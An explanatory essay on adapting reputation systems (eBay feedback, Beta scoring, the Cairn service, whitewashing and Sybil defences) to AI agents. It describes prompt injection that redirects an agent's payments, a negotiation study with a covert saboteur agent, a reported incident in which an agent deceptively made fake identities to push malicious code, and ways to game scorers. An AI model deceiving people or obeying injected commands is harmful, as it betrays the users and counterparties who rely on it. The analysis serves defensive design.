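# Can reputation systems built for human markets work for fast, hijackable AI agents?

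## What does a reputation system do, and what does it take for granted?

A reputation system collects reports on how a party behaved in past dealings and shows them to strangers considering a deal with it. Familiar online examples are eBay sellers' feedback scores, Uber drivers' star ratings and Airbnb hosts' reviews. These systems rate people and businesses, but developers now want to rate AI agents too. An AI agent acts on someone's behalf, for example by booking a trip or managing a portfolio. It consists of a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) combined with instructions, tools and memory. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, already specifies public registries for agents' identities and ratings.

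All of these systems help a buyer decide whether to trust a seller she has never met. In an antique shop she can check a plate for cracks, but on eBay she can't inspect it and normally pays before it ships, so the seller can exaggerate its condition, send it late or keep it. Buyers who expect this bid less, sellers whose plates are worth more leave, and the market shrinks. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) takes this reasoning from George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons" and treats reputation scores as the online substitute for the shop front and the neighbours' opinion of the seller.

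### Prediction and discipline

A seller's public record can help a buyer in two ways. It lets her predict how the seller will behave, and it gives the seller a reason to behave well, because future buyers will read about this sale too. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) calls reputation both an informational device and a sanctioning institution. Uber ratings are its example of both. Passengers may avoid a driver with a low rating, and Uber removes drivers whose ratings fall below a certain threshold.

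A reputation system can forecast behaviour without deterring bad behaviour. Forecasting needs only regularity, so an insurer can forecast hail without deterring it. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) calibrated a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that after 25 transactions the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type is above 95%. That is fast, but the figure comes from a model, and knowing a seller's type helps only if it hasn't changed by the next sale.

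*Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* studies discipline on its own by assuming that everyone already knows the sellers' costs and abilities. Buyers are unsure only whether the seller will make an effort this time, and a good mechanism induces effort as often as possible.

In real markets, ratings both discipline sellers and help buyers predict how sellers will behave. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from answering a bad rating with one of their own, which made buyers' ratings more informative. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that sellers with poorer ratings before the change tended to get better ratings afterwards, but still trailed the rest. The improvement looks like the effect of discipline, and the remaining gap is the kind of lasting difference between sellers that makes prediction possible.

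### What a good record earned one postcard dealer

When an auction for a batch of vintage postcards closed on eBay in the early 2000s, the winner paid and the dealer shipped. Buyer and seller could then rate each other +1, 0 or −1 and add a one-line comment. eBay counted the distinct users who had left the dealer a positive, subtracted those who had left a negative, and showed the result on the page of every item the dealer listed, where the next buyer saw it before bidding. Clicking on the number brought up a breakdown by period and the comments, newest first. A new member started at zero, with a sunglasses icon beside the name for the first 30 days. About half of all buyers left a rating, and sellers received a negative only about 1% of the time.

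Resnick and colleagues ran an experiment on eBay to measure how much a seller's score is worth. Simply comparing sellers with high and low scores could mislead, because sellers with long records may also write better listings, answer emails faster and stock nicer goods. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was a postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and a single negative. He opened seven new eBay identities and put together 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. In each pair, one lot was randomly assigned to his established name and the other to a new one. The two lots went on sale in different weeks so that bidders would not notice the pairing, and Swanson gave every buyer the same service. The researchers excluded two pairs because he had listed them at unequal starting prices, which left 198.

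The established name sold 63% of its lots and the new names 56%. Taking prices and failed sales together, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established name. The estimate is not very precise, since it passes a one-sided significance test (p = 0.044) but its 95% interval just includes zero. Part of the premium may also reflect bidders' earlier dealings with the dealer rather than his public score. People who had rated him before the experiment accounted for 24% of the bidder-and-lot combinations under his established name, against 11% under the new names.

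In a second, smaller experiment, the team bought lots from three of the new identities to leave them one or two negatives, then compared them with new identities that had none, over 35 more pairs. The sellers with negatives sold 40% of their lots and those without sold 46%, a difference well within chance, and prices did not differ measurably either. Yet an early negative predicted later problems in one day of eBay sales from 1999. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positives, 0.71% of sales ended in a neutral or negative rating when the seller had a clean record, and 2.50% when the seller had exactly one earlier blemish. Resnick and colleagues conjecture that most buyers in the experiment looked at the net score on the listing and never clicked through to the comments. The experiment's sample was small, and the planted negatives came from accounts with no history of their own, so buyers may also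 have distrusted them.

What do these numbers imply for discipline? Suppose that cheating once brings a gain *g*, and that the resulting bad mark costs the seller a premium *p* on each of the next *n* sales. Ignoring any discount for the future, honesty pays when

*n* × *p* > *g*.

At the median selling price of $14.99, the premium came to about $1.23. If the dealer could keep the $14.99 by sending nothing, losing the premium on 13 later sales would outweigh the gain. Thirteen sales is not many for someone who lists dozens of items a week. But one negative rating probably would not eliminate the premium, and Resnick and colleagues had no estimate of how often a seller could cheat before it disappeared.

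### Ratings that drift upwards

If only 1% of ratings are negative, either nearly everyone is satisfied or the dissatisfied keep quiet. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) examined this question using data from a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming or data entry. The average public rating of workers rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of five-star ratings rose from 33% to 85%. To check whether better work explained the rise, they compared the stars with employers' written comments. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. They estimate that laxer standards account for more than half of the increase in scores over a six-year period.

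The platform also asked employers, in confidence, whether they would hire the same person again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more.

After collecting private feedback for ten months, the platform began publishing it as averages over batches of ratings, so workers normally could not tell which employer had given which score. The private scores started rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Fear of retaliation cannot easily explain the rise, since the batches hid the raters. Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers did not want to damage a worker's prospects.

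It is hard for one rating both to discipline people and to predict how they will behave. Ratings discipline people because a bad one can hurt them, but raters are lenient for the same reason, which makes the ratings less accurate as predictions. This effect is probably weaker where dealings are less personal, as with products on Amazon, where ratings are more spread out.

### The assumptions

Hu and colleagues went through game theory, evolutionary biology, institutional economics and research on multi-agent software, and drew from them eight conditions that a reputation system depends on. In plain words:

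- The party with the score persists, so that last year's ratings belong to whoever ships the parcel tomorrow.
- Past conduct predicts future conduct, at least for a while. The Beta model, which counts good and bad outcomes and reads from them the probability that the next one is good, in its original form assumes outright that behaviour does not change.
- The same parties keep coming back. A seller on the last sale before retirement has no future business to protect.
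- The community keeps records, and the rated party also remembers what happened to it.
- Other people can see outcomes, or get reliable reports of them, and can trace them to the right party.
- A bad mark hurts whoever earned it.
- A new name costs something; otherwise a cheat can shed the bad marks and start again.
- Onlookers notice what happens to cheats and adjust their own behaviour.

Hu and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund that gives a threshold for how visible conduct must be. In societies where people help strangers because others will hear of it, helping can last only if *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the probability of knowing the other person's reputation, *c* is the cost of helping and *b* is the benefit to the person helped. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 4, people need to know the reputations of more than a quarter of those they meet.

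Hu and colleagues regard all eight conditions as necessary, trace them to the human body (which persists, suffers and can't easily be copied), and conclude that reputation cannot apply to AI agents. The list is useful even if one rejects that conclusion, but "necessary" seems too strong for forecasting. Whether a seller minds a bad mark, or other sellers take note of it, matters only for discipline. Human markets have also worked with some of the conditions only partly met. On eBay, anyone could easily register again and start from zero. Sellers who did so were at a disadvantage because buyers were wary of newcomers, and the 8.1% in the postcard experiment is one measure of that wariness.

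The ninth assumption, which most models leave unstated, is that feedback arrives before the same party has done much more harm. Sirur and Muller's *The Reputation Lag Attack* studies what happens when this assumption fails. The attacker exploits the time that bad news takes to spread, cheating people who would have refused to deal had they heard it. Earlier surveys of reputation systems omitted the attack, as did some later ones. Sirur and Muller knew of no well-reported real case, though they suspect that observers may have classified some cases as something else.

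Feedback delay is the time between a harmful act and when the next counterparty (whoever deals with the rated party and must decide whether to trust it) can see the act in the score. Exposure is the harm the rated party can do in that time. Human markets can work with long delays. In the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, each side has 14 days to leave feedback, and if only one side does, the platform withholds the rating until the 14 days are over. A freelancer can finish only a limited number of jobs in that time, so exposure stays small despite the delay.

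### Where AI agents fit badly

In theory, the economics of reputation carries over to AI agents fairly easily. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (2025) defines an agent's reputation much as an economist would define a seller's, as the updated belief about its type given its history. The paper's model also allows an agent to work many jobs at once, since copies are easy to make and computing cost is the main limit.

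The first problem is what the word "agent" refers to. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. An agent's behaviour depends on its configuration, which is the model, instructions, tools and memory it has at the time. The operator can change any of these between two jobs without changing the agent's name or score. Agents with different names may also be closely related. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which most agents rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini).

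Agents can also be hijacked through prompt injection. The nearest human equivalents are the confidence trick and the stolen password. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore plant a command in a web page or email that the agent will read, such as an order to send the payment to a different account. If the attack succeeds, the agent serves the attacker under its own name and with its good score intact.

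Speed strains the assumption about timing, because an agent that closed one deal a second would close about 1.2 million in a 14-day feedback window. Easily created identities strain the assumptions that the rated party persists and that new names are hard to get. An operator can relaunch an agent with a bad reputation under a new name (whitewashing) or run many names that praise one another (a Sybil attack). Hijacking strains the assumptions about continuity and attribution. A thousand honest transactions are weak evidence of what an agent will do once it reads an attacker's text, and the resulting bad rating falls on an operator who may not have intended the behavior.

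## How does a Beta model turn ratings into a score?

eBay's net feedback score keeps growing as long as a seller keeps selling. A seller with 1,000 positives and 100 negatives scores 900, while one with 100 positives and no negatives scores only 100. A buyer who wants to know whether the next parcel will arrive should probably prefer the second. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed using the probability that the next deal goes well as the score. Many later systems build on their formula, including several for AI agents.

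### From counting to a probability

Imagine that a party's deals go well with a fixed probability *p* that nobody knows. Before any ratings come in, the model treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given *p*, a particular sequence of *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones has probability

*p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ.

By Bayes' rule, the same expression gives the relative plausibility of each value of *p* once the ratings are in. Statisticians call a curve of this shape a Beta distribution, and the score is the average value of *p* under it. To find that average, divide the area under *p* × *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ by the area under *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ˢ. The area under *p*ᵃ(1 − *p*)ᵇ is *a*! *b*!/(*a* + *b* + 1)!, so nearly everything cancels:

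score = (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

This amounts to adding one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one to the record, then taking the share of good ratings. A newcomer starts at 1/2. Seven good ratings and one bad give 8/10, or 0.8, compared with a raw share of 0.875. The two eBay sellers score 0.91 and 0.99.

The score alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A party with 700 good outcomes and 100 bad ones scores 0.87, not far from the 0.8 of the party with seven good outcomes and one bad. But the curve for the longer record is about a tenth as wide, with a standard deviation of 0.012 against 0.12. Anyone about to hand over a large sum would want to know which kind of record the score came from.

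Jøsang and Ismail also let a rater split a rating, say half good and half bad, and let the platform give more weight to ratings of expensive deals. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making some honest sales. Weighting ratings in proportion to the money involved makes it much harder to prepare a fraud like this with cheap sales. The platform can also discount each rating according to the rater's own record, so that praise from someone with no record counts for nothing.

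Jøsang and Haller (2007), in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, extended the Beta model to ratings with several levels. On a five-level scale scored from 0 to 1, a service with ten middle ratings and one with five of the worst and five of the best both average 0.5. Their system can keep a separate probability for each level, so a counterparty can see that the second service is riskier.

### Forgetting by count and forgetting by the clock

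Parties change, so Jøsang and Ismail added a forgetting factor *f* between 0 and 1. Each time a rating arrives, the platform multiplies the old counts by *f* and then adds the new rating:

*r* ← *f* × *r* + new good, *s* ← *f* × *s* + new bad.

If a party receives 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones, its score without forgetting (*f* = 1) falls back to 0.5 only at the last bad rating. With *f* = 0.9, the score drops below 0.5 at the seventh bad rating and ends at 0.14.

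The faster response also limits how high the score can go. As good ratings accumulate, *r* approaches 1/(1 − *f*) but never exceeds it. At *f* = 0.9, the whole record never counts for more than ten ratings, and the score can't exceed 11/12, or about 0.92, even after a million good deals. A party that fails once in a thousand deals then gets much the same score as one that fails once in fifty.

Jøsang and Haller age ratings by time period instead. At the end of each period, the platform shrinks the old counts once, however many ratings came in. The two methods differ most for parties that receive very few or very many ratings.

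If old ratings lose weight only when new ones arrive, a party that gets no new ratings keeps its score indefinitely. If they lose weight with time, the counts shrink towards zero, the two imaginary ratings make up more of the total, and the score moves back towards 1/2. After one half-life (the time in which old ratings lose half their weight), the score for seven good ratings and one bad one falls from 0.8 to 0.75.

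*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a protocol for AI agents that vote on what to admit to a shared knowledge base. It handles periods without ratings differently, by fading the imaginary ratings along with the real ones. An idle agent with a score of 0.8 keeps that score, but its next rating changes the score more than it would have before the idle period. In a simulation with 100 agents, weighting votes by reputation (a Beta score combined with a measure of which agents trust which) improved the precision of the group's decisions by 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and 6.9 under stress.

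The better way to handle a gap in ratings depends on the agent. If an operator may have changed an agent's configuration during a month without ratings, letting the score drift back to 1/2 seems right, because the old record may describe a different system. But the same drift also raises the score of a bad agent that simply waits, a problem Johnson's version avoids.

Suppose a busy agent with a long clean record receives ten ratings a day and then turns bad. With *f* = 0.9 per rating, its score falls below 0.5 after seven bad deals, in less than a day. With a three-day half-life, the score takes three days and 30 bad deals to fall to 0.5, and a faster agent can make more bad deals in that time. Forgetting per rating, however, lets a bad agent outweigh its past ratings with a handful of quick, easy, well-rated jobs.

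### When behaviour switches

The counting argument began by assuming a fixed *p*. Hu and colleagues, who deny that reputation can apply to AI agents, treat the Beta system as the strongest case of this assumption. They quote Jøsang and Ismail as calling behaviour "representable by a fixed probability distribution", but the phrase comes from ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone's *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (2009). Jøsang and Ismail's paper includes forgetting because behaviour may change, so the criticism fits the basic formula better than the full system. It is harder to say whether forgetting deals with such changes adequately.

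ElSalamouny and colleagues first show how sharply a score can change when it discounts older ratings. After five good outcomes, the plain formula gives 0.86, and one bad outcome lowers that to 0.75. With *f* = 0.5, the score falls from 0.75 to just under 0.5 after the same bad outcome. Whether the larger drop is an overreaction depends on whether the party has really changed.

They then modelled a party with four hidden states, in which deals succeed with probability 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. "Stability" is the probability that the party stays in the same state from one deal to the next. They derived a formula for the average squared gap between the Beta score and the true probability of success, and plotted it for different forgetting factors.

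When stability was below one half, the best policy was to forget nothing, because the party had usually moved to another state by the next deal and its long-run average predicted better than its latest results. At a stability of exactly 1, behaviour never changes, so forgetting only discards good evidence. Forgetting helps in between, when a party stays in one state for long stretches and switches occasionally. Even then, a forgetting factor that is too low bases the score on a few noisy ratings, and one too close to 1 mixes ratings from the current state with those from all the old ones.

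Above a stability of 0.9, the error became very sensitive to the choice of factor. An AI agent that behaves consistently until its operator swaps the underlying model would fall in this range. Another research group had suggested *f* = 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of ratings over which behaviour stays the same, but gave no way to estimate *m*.

A hidden Markov model represents the switching directly. It assumes that the party moves between a few unseen states, each with its own success rate, and uses the outcomes so far to infer which state the party is probably in now. ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen, in *HMM-based Trust Model*, illustrate it with a party that has two states. In the good state 95% of deals succeed, and the party leaves that state with probability 0.1 at each step. In the bad state 5% succeed, and it leaves with probability 0.12. Working through the formulas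 for a party with 50 good outcomes in a row gives these forecasts for the next deal:

| | Beta, no forgetting | Beta, *f* = 0.9 | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 50 good outcomes | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| After one bad outcome | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| After two bad outcomes | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.18 |

The hidden Markov model reacts so strongly because failures are rare in the good state, so a single failure is good evidence of a switch. This comparison makes the model look better than it would in practice, because here it starts with the correct success and switching rates instead of having to learn them from the ratings.

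In simulations, ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen fitted two-state hidden Markov models to histories of 300 outcomes from the same kind of four-state party. These models forecast more accurately than Beta scores when behaviour switched often. When behaviour was stable, a Beta score with the best forgetting factor did slightly better than the hidden Markov model, but Beta scores with most other factors did worse. Finding the best factor from ratings alone is hard.

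If an AI agent has never misbehaved, its history contains no examples of the bad state to learn from. The sharp drop in the table would then be missing at the agent's first switch to bad behavior, when counterparties most need it.

### Cairn, a Beta scorer for AI agents

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a public service on which AI agents can look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and rate it afterwards. A rating *v* runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). It also carries a weight *w*, normally 1 if the rater actually used the thing and 0.5 if it only inspected it. When a rating arrives *t* days after the previous one, Cairn updates the two counts as follows:

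*r* ← *r* × 2^(−*t*/3) + *w* × *v*

*s* ← *s* × 2^(−*t*/3) + *w* × (1 − *v*)

Old ratings therefore lose half their weight every three days. Cairn computes the usual Beta average, *m* = (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), and a confidence value that grows with the amount of evidence, *c* = (*r* + *s*)/(*r* + *s* + 3). The published score mixes the average with 1/2:

score = *c* × *m* + (1 − *c*) × 1/2.

Statisticians call this pull towards a default value shrinkage. Chard and colleagues want to limit any single rater's influence. In their example, a new entity receives one rating of 0 at full weight. Then *r* = 0 and *s* = 1, so *m* = 1/3 and *c* = 1/4. The score is 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 11/24, or 0.458, as they report. Three such ratings in quick succession would lower the score to 0.35, and ten would lower it to 0.18.

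A single rating barely moves a newcomer's score. This protects the newcomer from one malicious rater, but it also means that after one true report of serious harm, the next counterparty sees 0.458 instead of 0.5. Cairn returns the confidence value with the score, and by default it doesn't recommend entities with confidence below 0.3. That default excludes every entity with only one rating, however good or bad.

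Three-day forgetting also makes reputations short-lived. The earlier record of seven good outcomes and one bad scores 0.72 on Cairn while fresh. After three days without new ratings it scores 0.64, and after nine days its confidence has dropped to 0.25, too low for a recommendation. Ten of the worst possible ratings fade just as quickly. After nine days without new ratings, the score has risen from 0.18 to 0.44 and the confidence is just under 0.3, so an agent with a very bad record looks almost like an unknown one.

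### Cairn against dishonest agents

Chard and colleagues tested the scorer in a simulation in which agents repeatedly pick another agent, give it a task, see whether it succeeds and rate it. They used six kinds of agent:

| Behaviour | How it performs tasks | How it rates others |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | always correctly | truthfully |
| Faulty | correctly with a fixed probability | truthfully |
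| Persistent liar | always wrongly | truthfully |
| Slanderer | always wrongly | gives everyone 0 |
| Colluder | correctly only for its own clique | gives the clique 1 and others 0 |
| Camouflage | correctly at first, then always wrongly | truthfully |

They averaged the results over 100 random seeds. They also pulled scores towards 1/2 more strongly than the live service does, by using 5 instead of 3 in the confidence formula.

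For faulty agents, the final score differed from the true success rate by only 0.017 on average. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the live formula needs about 85 ratings' worth of fresh evidence to bring the error from shrinkage alone down to that level. With a three-day half-life, the agent would have to receive about 20 ratings every day to maintain that much evidence. When Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's search function, the live service held 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, an average of about four each.

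The scorer caught 95% of the camouflaged agents within the simulated period and the rest in longer runs, but detection wasn't permanent. When agents chose partners with a probability proportional to their scores, a detected agent got little work, its bad ratings faded, and other agents eventually tried it again. It then failed them and received new bad ratings. Each time the old ratings fade, another task fails, but the fading also gives a repaired agent a chance to rebuild its score.

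Slander did almost no damage while slanderers were a minority, but as they neared half, the system began to condemn nearly all honest agents. The formula explains why the change is abrupt. If a share *d* of an honest agent's ratings are 0 and the rest are 1, its score settles near 1 − *d*, which crosses 1/2 when half the ratings are false. Colluding cliques likewise escaped detection once they were no longer a minority. Jøsang and Ismail suggested discounting ratings by the rater's record, which Cairn's formula doesn't do. Discounting could help against slanderers known to be unreliable, but a dishonest majority can also ruin the records of honest raters.

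Chard and colleagues found that how well the system detected liars depended heavily on how agents chose their partners. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and equals 1 when both are perfect. F1 was 1.00 when agents picked partners at random, and 0.94 when they favoured high scores but still sometimes tried low-scored agents. It fell to 0.07 when they worked only with agents whose score was at least 0.5 and whose confidence was at least 0.2.

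Under the simulation's settings, a single rating of the lowest value reduces a new liar's score from 0.5 to 0.47, with a confidence of only 0.17. That is enough to fail the filter, so nobody tries the liar again and the system never gets enough ratings to identify it. The effect of that one rating then fades. A strict filter would also shut out every newcomer, since an agent without ratings has zero confidence.

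The filter may well have protected agents even with an F1 of 0.07, because a lying agent with no customers can't fail anyone. But the record becomes useless for other decisions, such as whether to ban the agent or what to tell another platform. Occasionally giving low-scored agents a harmless test job would provide new evidence.

All the agents in this simulation follow fixed scripts, whereas a real operator can read Cairn's formula and plan around it. An agent could sabotage only the most valuable of every five jobs and keep a score near 0.8, well above the filter's threshold. Another could cheat in a burst and then lie low for nine days. The raters are also scripted, so none of them starts lying when it becomes beneficial, rates a partner leniently out of sympathy, or mistakes a wrong answer for a right one. No agent changes its behaviour in response to its own score, so the simulation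 tests only how well scores predict behaviour, not whether they deter bad behaviour. Chard and colleagues also rated real agents on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, but that study tested the quality of the ratings rather than resistance to attack.

### When language models supply the counts

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) replaced scripted raters with language models. Five AI agents negotiate over a project with five issues, such as budget and location, and a deal needs four of the five votes. One agent's secret goal is for the talks to fail, but it must give plausible public reasons for its votes. The same five agents then negotiate over new projects, and each honest agent carries only a trust score for each of the others from one negotiation to the next.

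In the Beta version of the experiment, each agent reads the transcript after a game and counts the good and bad things each other agent did. A compromise that another party confirms counts as good, and dropping an endorsement without explanation counts as bad. A program scales the counts to give every game the same weight, then discounts earlier games and computes the Beta average. Older evidence therefore loses weight once per game, and a long negotiation with many incidents can't dominate the record, as it could if each incident counted as a separate rating.

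Sarker and colleagues compared the Beta model with two other methods, in which the language model scored its counterparts on fixed criteria or on criteria it chose itself. The best method varied by language model, but the Beta version reliably identified the saboteur in every condition. Agents with trust scores typically identified it within a few games.

The agents could tell from accurate trust scores who the saboteur was, but they made little use of the scores and did not reach significantly more agreements than they did without them. When the researchers also gave them explicit guidance on using trust in their decisions, agreement rates rose by up to 23 percentage points. However, every agent kept the same identity from game to game, so the saboteur could not get rid of its low score.

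## Can a score survive when a new identity costs almost nothing?

On an open network, unlike in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, an operator can often give an agent a new name for almost nothing. On Cairn, a very bad record takes more than a week to fade, but a new name immediately resets the score to 0.5, where every newcomer starts. This tactic, called whitewashing, means that no agent has to keep a score worse than a newcomer's.

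### Why newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models whitewashing as a game. In every round, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheaters earn nothing. When a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the complete and accurate record of every name, but taking a new name is free, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a true newcomer.

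If names were permanent, a simple rule would keep players honest: cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last round, and cheat anyone who didn't. The rule fails when new names are free. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round, so a player stays for ten rounds on average. An honest player earns about 10 in total, while a player who cheats in every round and returns each time under a new name earns about 20, because every partner takes the cheater for a newcomer and cooperates.

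Veterans can remove this advantage by making newcomers pay dues. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran cheats with some probability *q*. How large must *q* be? Write *a* for the share of players who leave after each round. Cheating gains a player 1 in the current round, whatever the partner does. In the next round, a newcomer earns 1 − 2*q*(1 − *a*) on average, since it meets a veteran with probability 1 − *a* and loses 2 if the veteran cheats. A veteran earns 1 + *aq*, since it sometimes meets a newcomer and gains an extra 1 by cheating. The gap between them is *q*(2 − *a*), and a player is still there to feel it with probability 1 − *a*. In a large population that makes no mistakes, cheating therefore stops paying when

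(1 − *a*) × (2 − *a*) × *q* ≥ 1.

For *a* = 0.1, *q* has to be at least 0.585. At that value, a newcomer earns −0.05 in its first round and about 1.06 in each later one, for a total of 9.47 over ten rounds. The serial whitewasher earns the same total, because veterans now cheat it in more than half of its rounds. With slightly higher dues, honesty is the better choice.

Even when nobody whitewashes, the dues lower the average payoff, because each time a veteran cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains only 1. In the example, honest players end up with 9.47 instead of 10, a loss of about 5%. If players stay for only four rounds on average, the loss rises to 14%. Below about 2.6 rounds, *q* would have to exceed 1, so even cheating every newcomer wouldn't deter whitewashing. An operator who launches an agent for one job and then deletes it is close to that case.

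Two other rules might spare honest newcomers, but both work poorly when players sometimes slip. Under the first, everyone stops cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. This would deter cheating, but a single slip or malicious player would end all cooperation. Under the second, newcomers pay dues only after rounds in which somebody cheated. With 1,000 players who each slip 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 passes without a slip, so newcomers would nearly always pay.

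Veterans must on average earn enough more than newcomers that they don't gain by cheating and starting again under a new identity. The least wasteful way to create this gap is through dues, in which veterans exploit newcomers, because part of what a newcomer loses goes to someone else. Letting newcomers start with small deals wastes more. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with a small but persistent rate of mistakes, no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone) yields substantially more cooperation than dues do.

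In practice, dues take many forms. New eBay sellers accept lower prices, as in the postcard experiment. Newcomers lose business under Cairn because, by default, it doesn't recommend entities with little evidence. The result also assumes that all records are accurate, so false ratings can only make the problem worse.

An entry fee can replace dues, and no value is lost if the platform shares the proceeds among the players. But a single fee works only if money matters equally to all of them. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones. When a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee has to be about 111 to deter the wealthy. Poor players stay out because ten rounds of cooperation are worth only 10 to them. A fee high enough to deter a large trading firm from relaunching its agents could also exclude hobbyists.

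Friedman and Resnick preferred a system in which a trusted intermediary certifies one name per person in each community. With a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, the intermediary can certify a name without seeing it, much as signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper also signs the page inside. People can then stay anonymous but can't shed their records. Anyone without a certificate looks suspicious, and certified newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment until they build a reputation. AI agents are easy to copy, so the limit of one name would have to apply to each operator, and the intermediary would need to be able to tell whether two applicants are different operators.

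### Telling names apart without an authority

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) considered whether computers that know one another only through messages could do the intermediary's job themselves. A computer can check a new name directly, by setting a test that one machine couldn't pass under two names at once. It can also accept a name if enough names it has already accepted vouch for it.

A typical test is a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computing to solve. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's computing power can pass as 1,000 participants. Everyone also has to receive a puzzle at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can solve one puzzle after another on the same machine and gain an unlimited number of identities.

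Vouching makes things worse, because if *k* vouchers are enough to admit a name, *k* colluding attackers can admit any number of fake ones. Even a lone attacker with a weak machine can get fake names admitted if honest participants run their tests at different times. It presents one name to *k* of them, a second name to another *k*, and so on. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers per name, it gets 100 names, each with ten honest vouchers.

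Sybil attacks would fail if all participants had nearly equal resources, tested every identity at the same time across the whole network, and required each identity to be vouched for by more participants than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system and concludes that someone has to act as an authority on identity, even if they aren't called one. For example, a network that identifies machines by their internet addresses relies on the organisation that allocates the addresses.

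Blockchain accounts depend on cryptographic keys. A signature can prove that today's message comes from the holder of the same key as yesterday's, but keys don't limit how many identities a person can have, because one person can generate a million of them.

Douceur's attackers fake identities deliberately, but an AI agent may do it without its operator's approval. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which an AI agent created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real open-source project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but the institute had given it open internet access, switched off the developer's filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs misconfigured the task so that it seemed impossible by permitted means. The institute can't say how likely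 such behaviour is under other conditions. The incident is still a reason not to treat an operator's honesty as proof that its agent's supporters are real.

### Copying the whole market

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation score is Sybil-proof, so a formula of this kind can't make fake names useless when they can't be kept out. The proof covers networks in which each link records how much one party trusts another.

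A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links, so that two parties who swapped all their links would also swap scores. Examples are eBay's net feedback score, the Beta score, and PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages by the links between them. The theorem excludes trivial scores, such as giving everyone the same number, because fake names can't improve them but counterparties learn nothing from them.

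A small example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a market has five agents, of which Ada has the highest score and Mallory the lowest. Mallory's operator registers five new names and has them rate one another exactly as the original five do. The network now has two identical halves, and swapping them leaves the pattern of ratings unchanged. A symmetric formula must therefore give Ada's copy the same score as Ada, so Mallory's operator now owns an agent that ties with the best in the market.

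Discounting each rating by the rater's own record, as Jøsang and Ismail suggested, doesn't help here because the fake raters have records as good as those of the real ones. Loiseau (2016) adds in the lecture slides *Network Economics* that the theorem holds even if the attacker can create only one extra name. A platform that charges a commission on every rated deal would make copying more expensive, but the formula still couldn't distinguish the two halves.

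No real participant links to the copied half, though. If Alice computes scores by starting from herself and following links to the parties she trusts, and then to those they trust, she never reaches the copied half. Her scores aren't symmetric, because they depend on her position in the network. Cheng and Friedman showed that some scores of this kind are Sybil-proof.

Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* calls full personalisation necessary for a Sybil-proof system. But a platform can also break the symmetry by starting from a fixed set of trusted accounts and showing everyone the same scores. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes SybilRank as a defence of this type, which works if honest accounts have many links to one another and few to fake ones. However, somebody has to choose the trusted accounts, which brings back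 an authority.

### Trust as a flow

Maximum flow is one way to compute a score from Alice's position. Each link is like a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust. Alice's score for another party is the largest amount that could flow from her to that party through all the pipes together.

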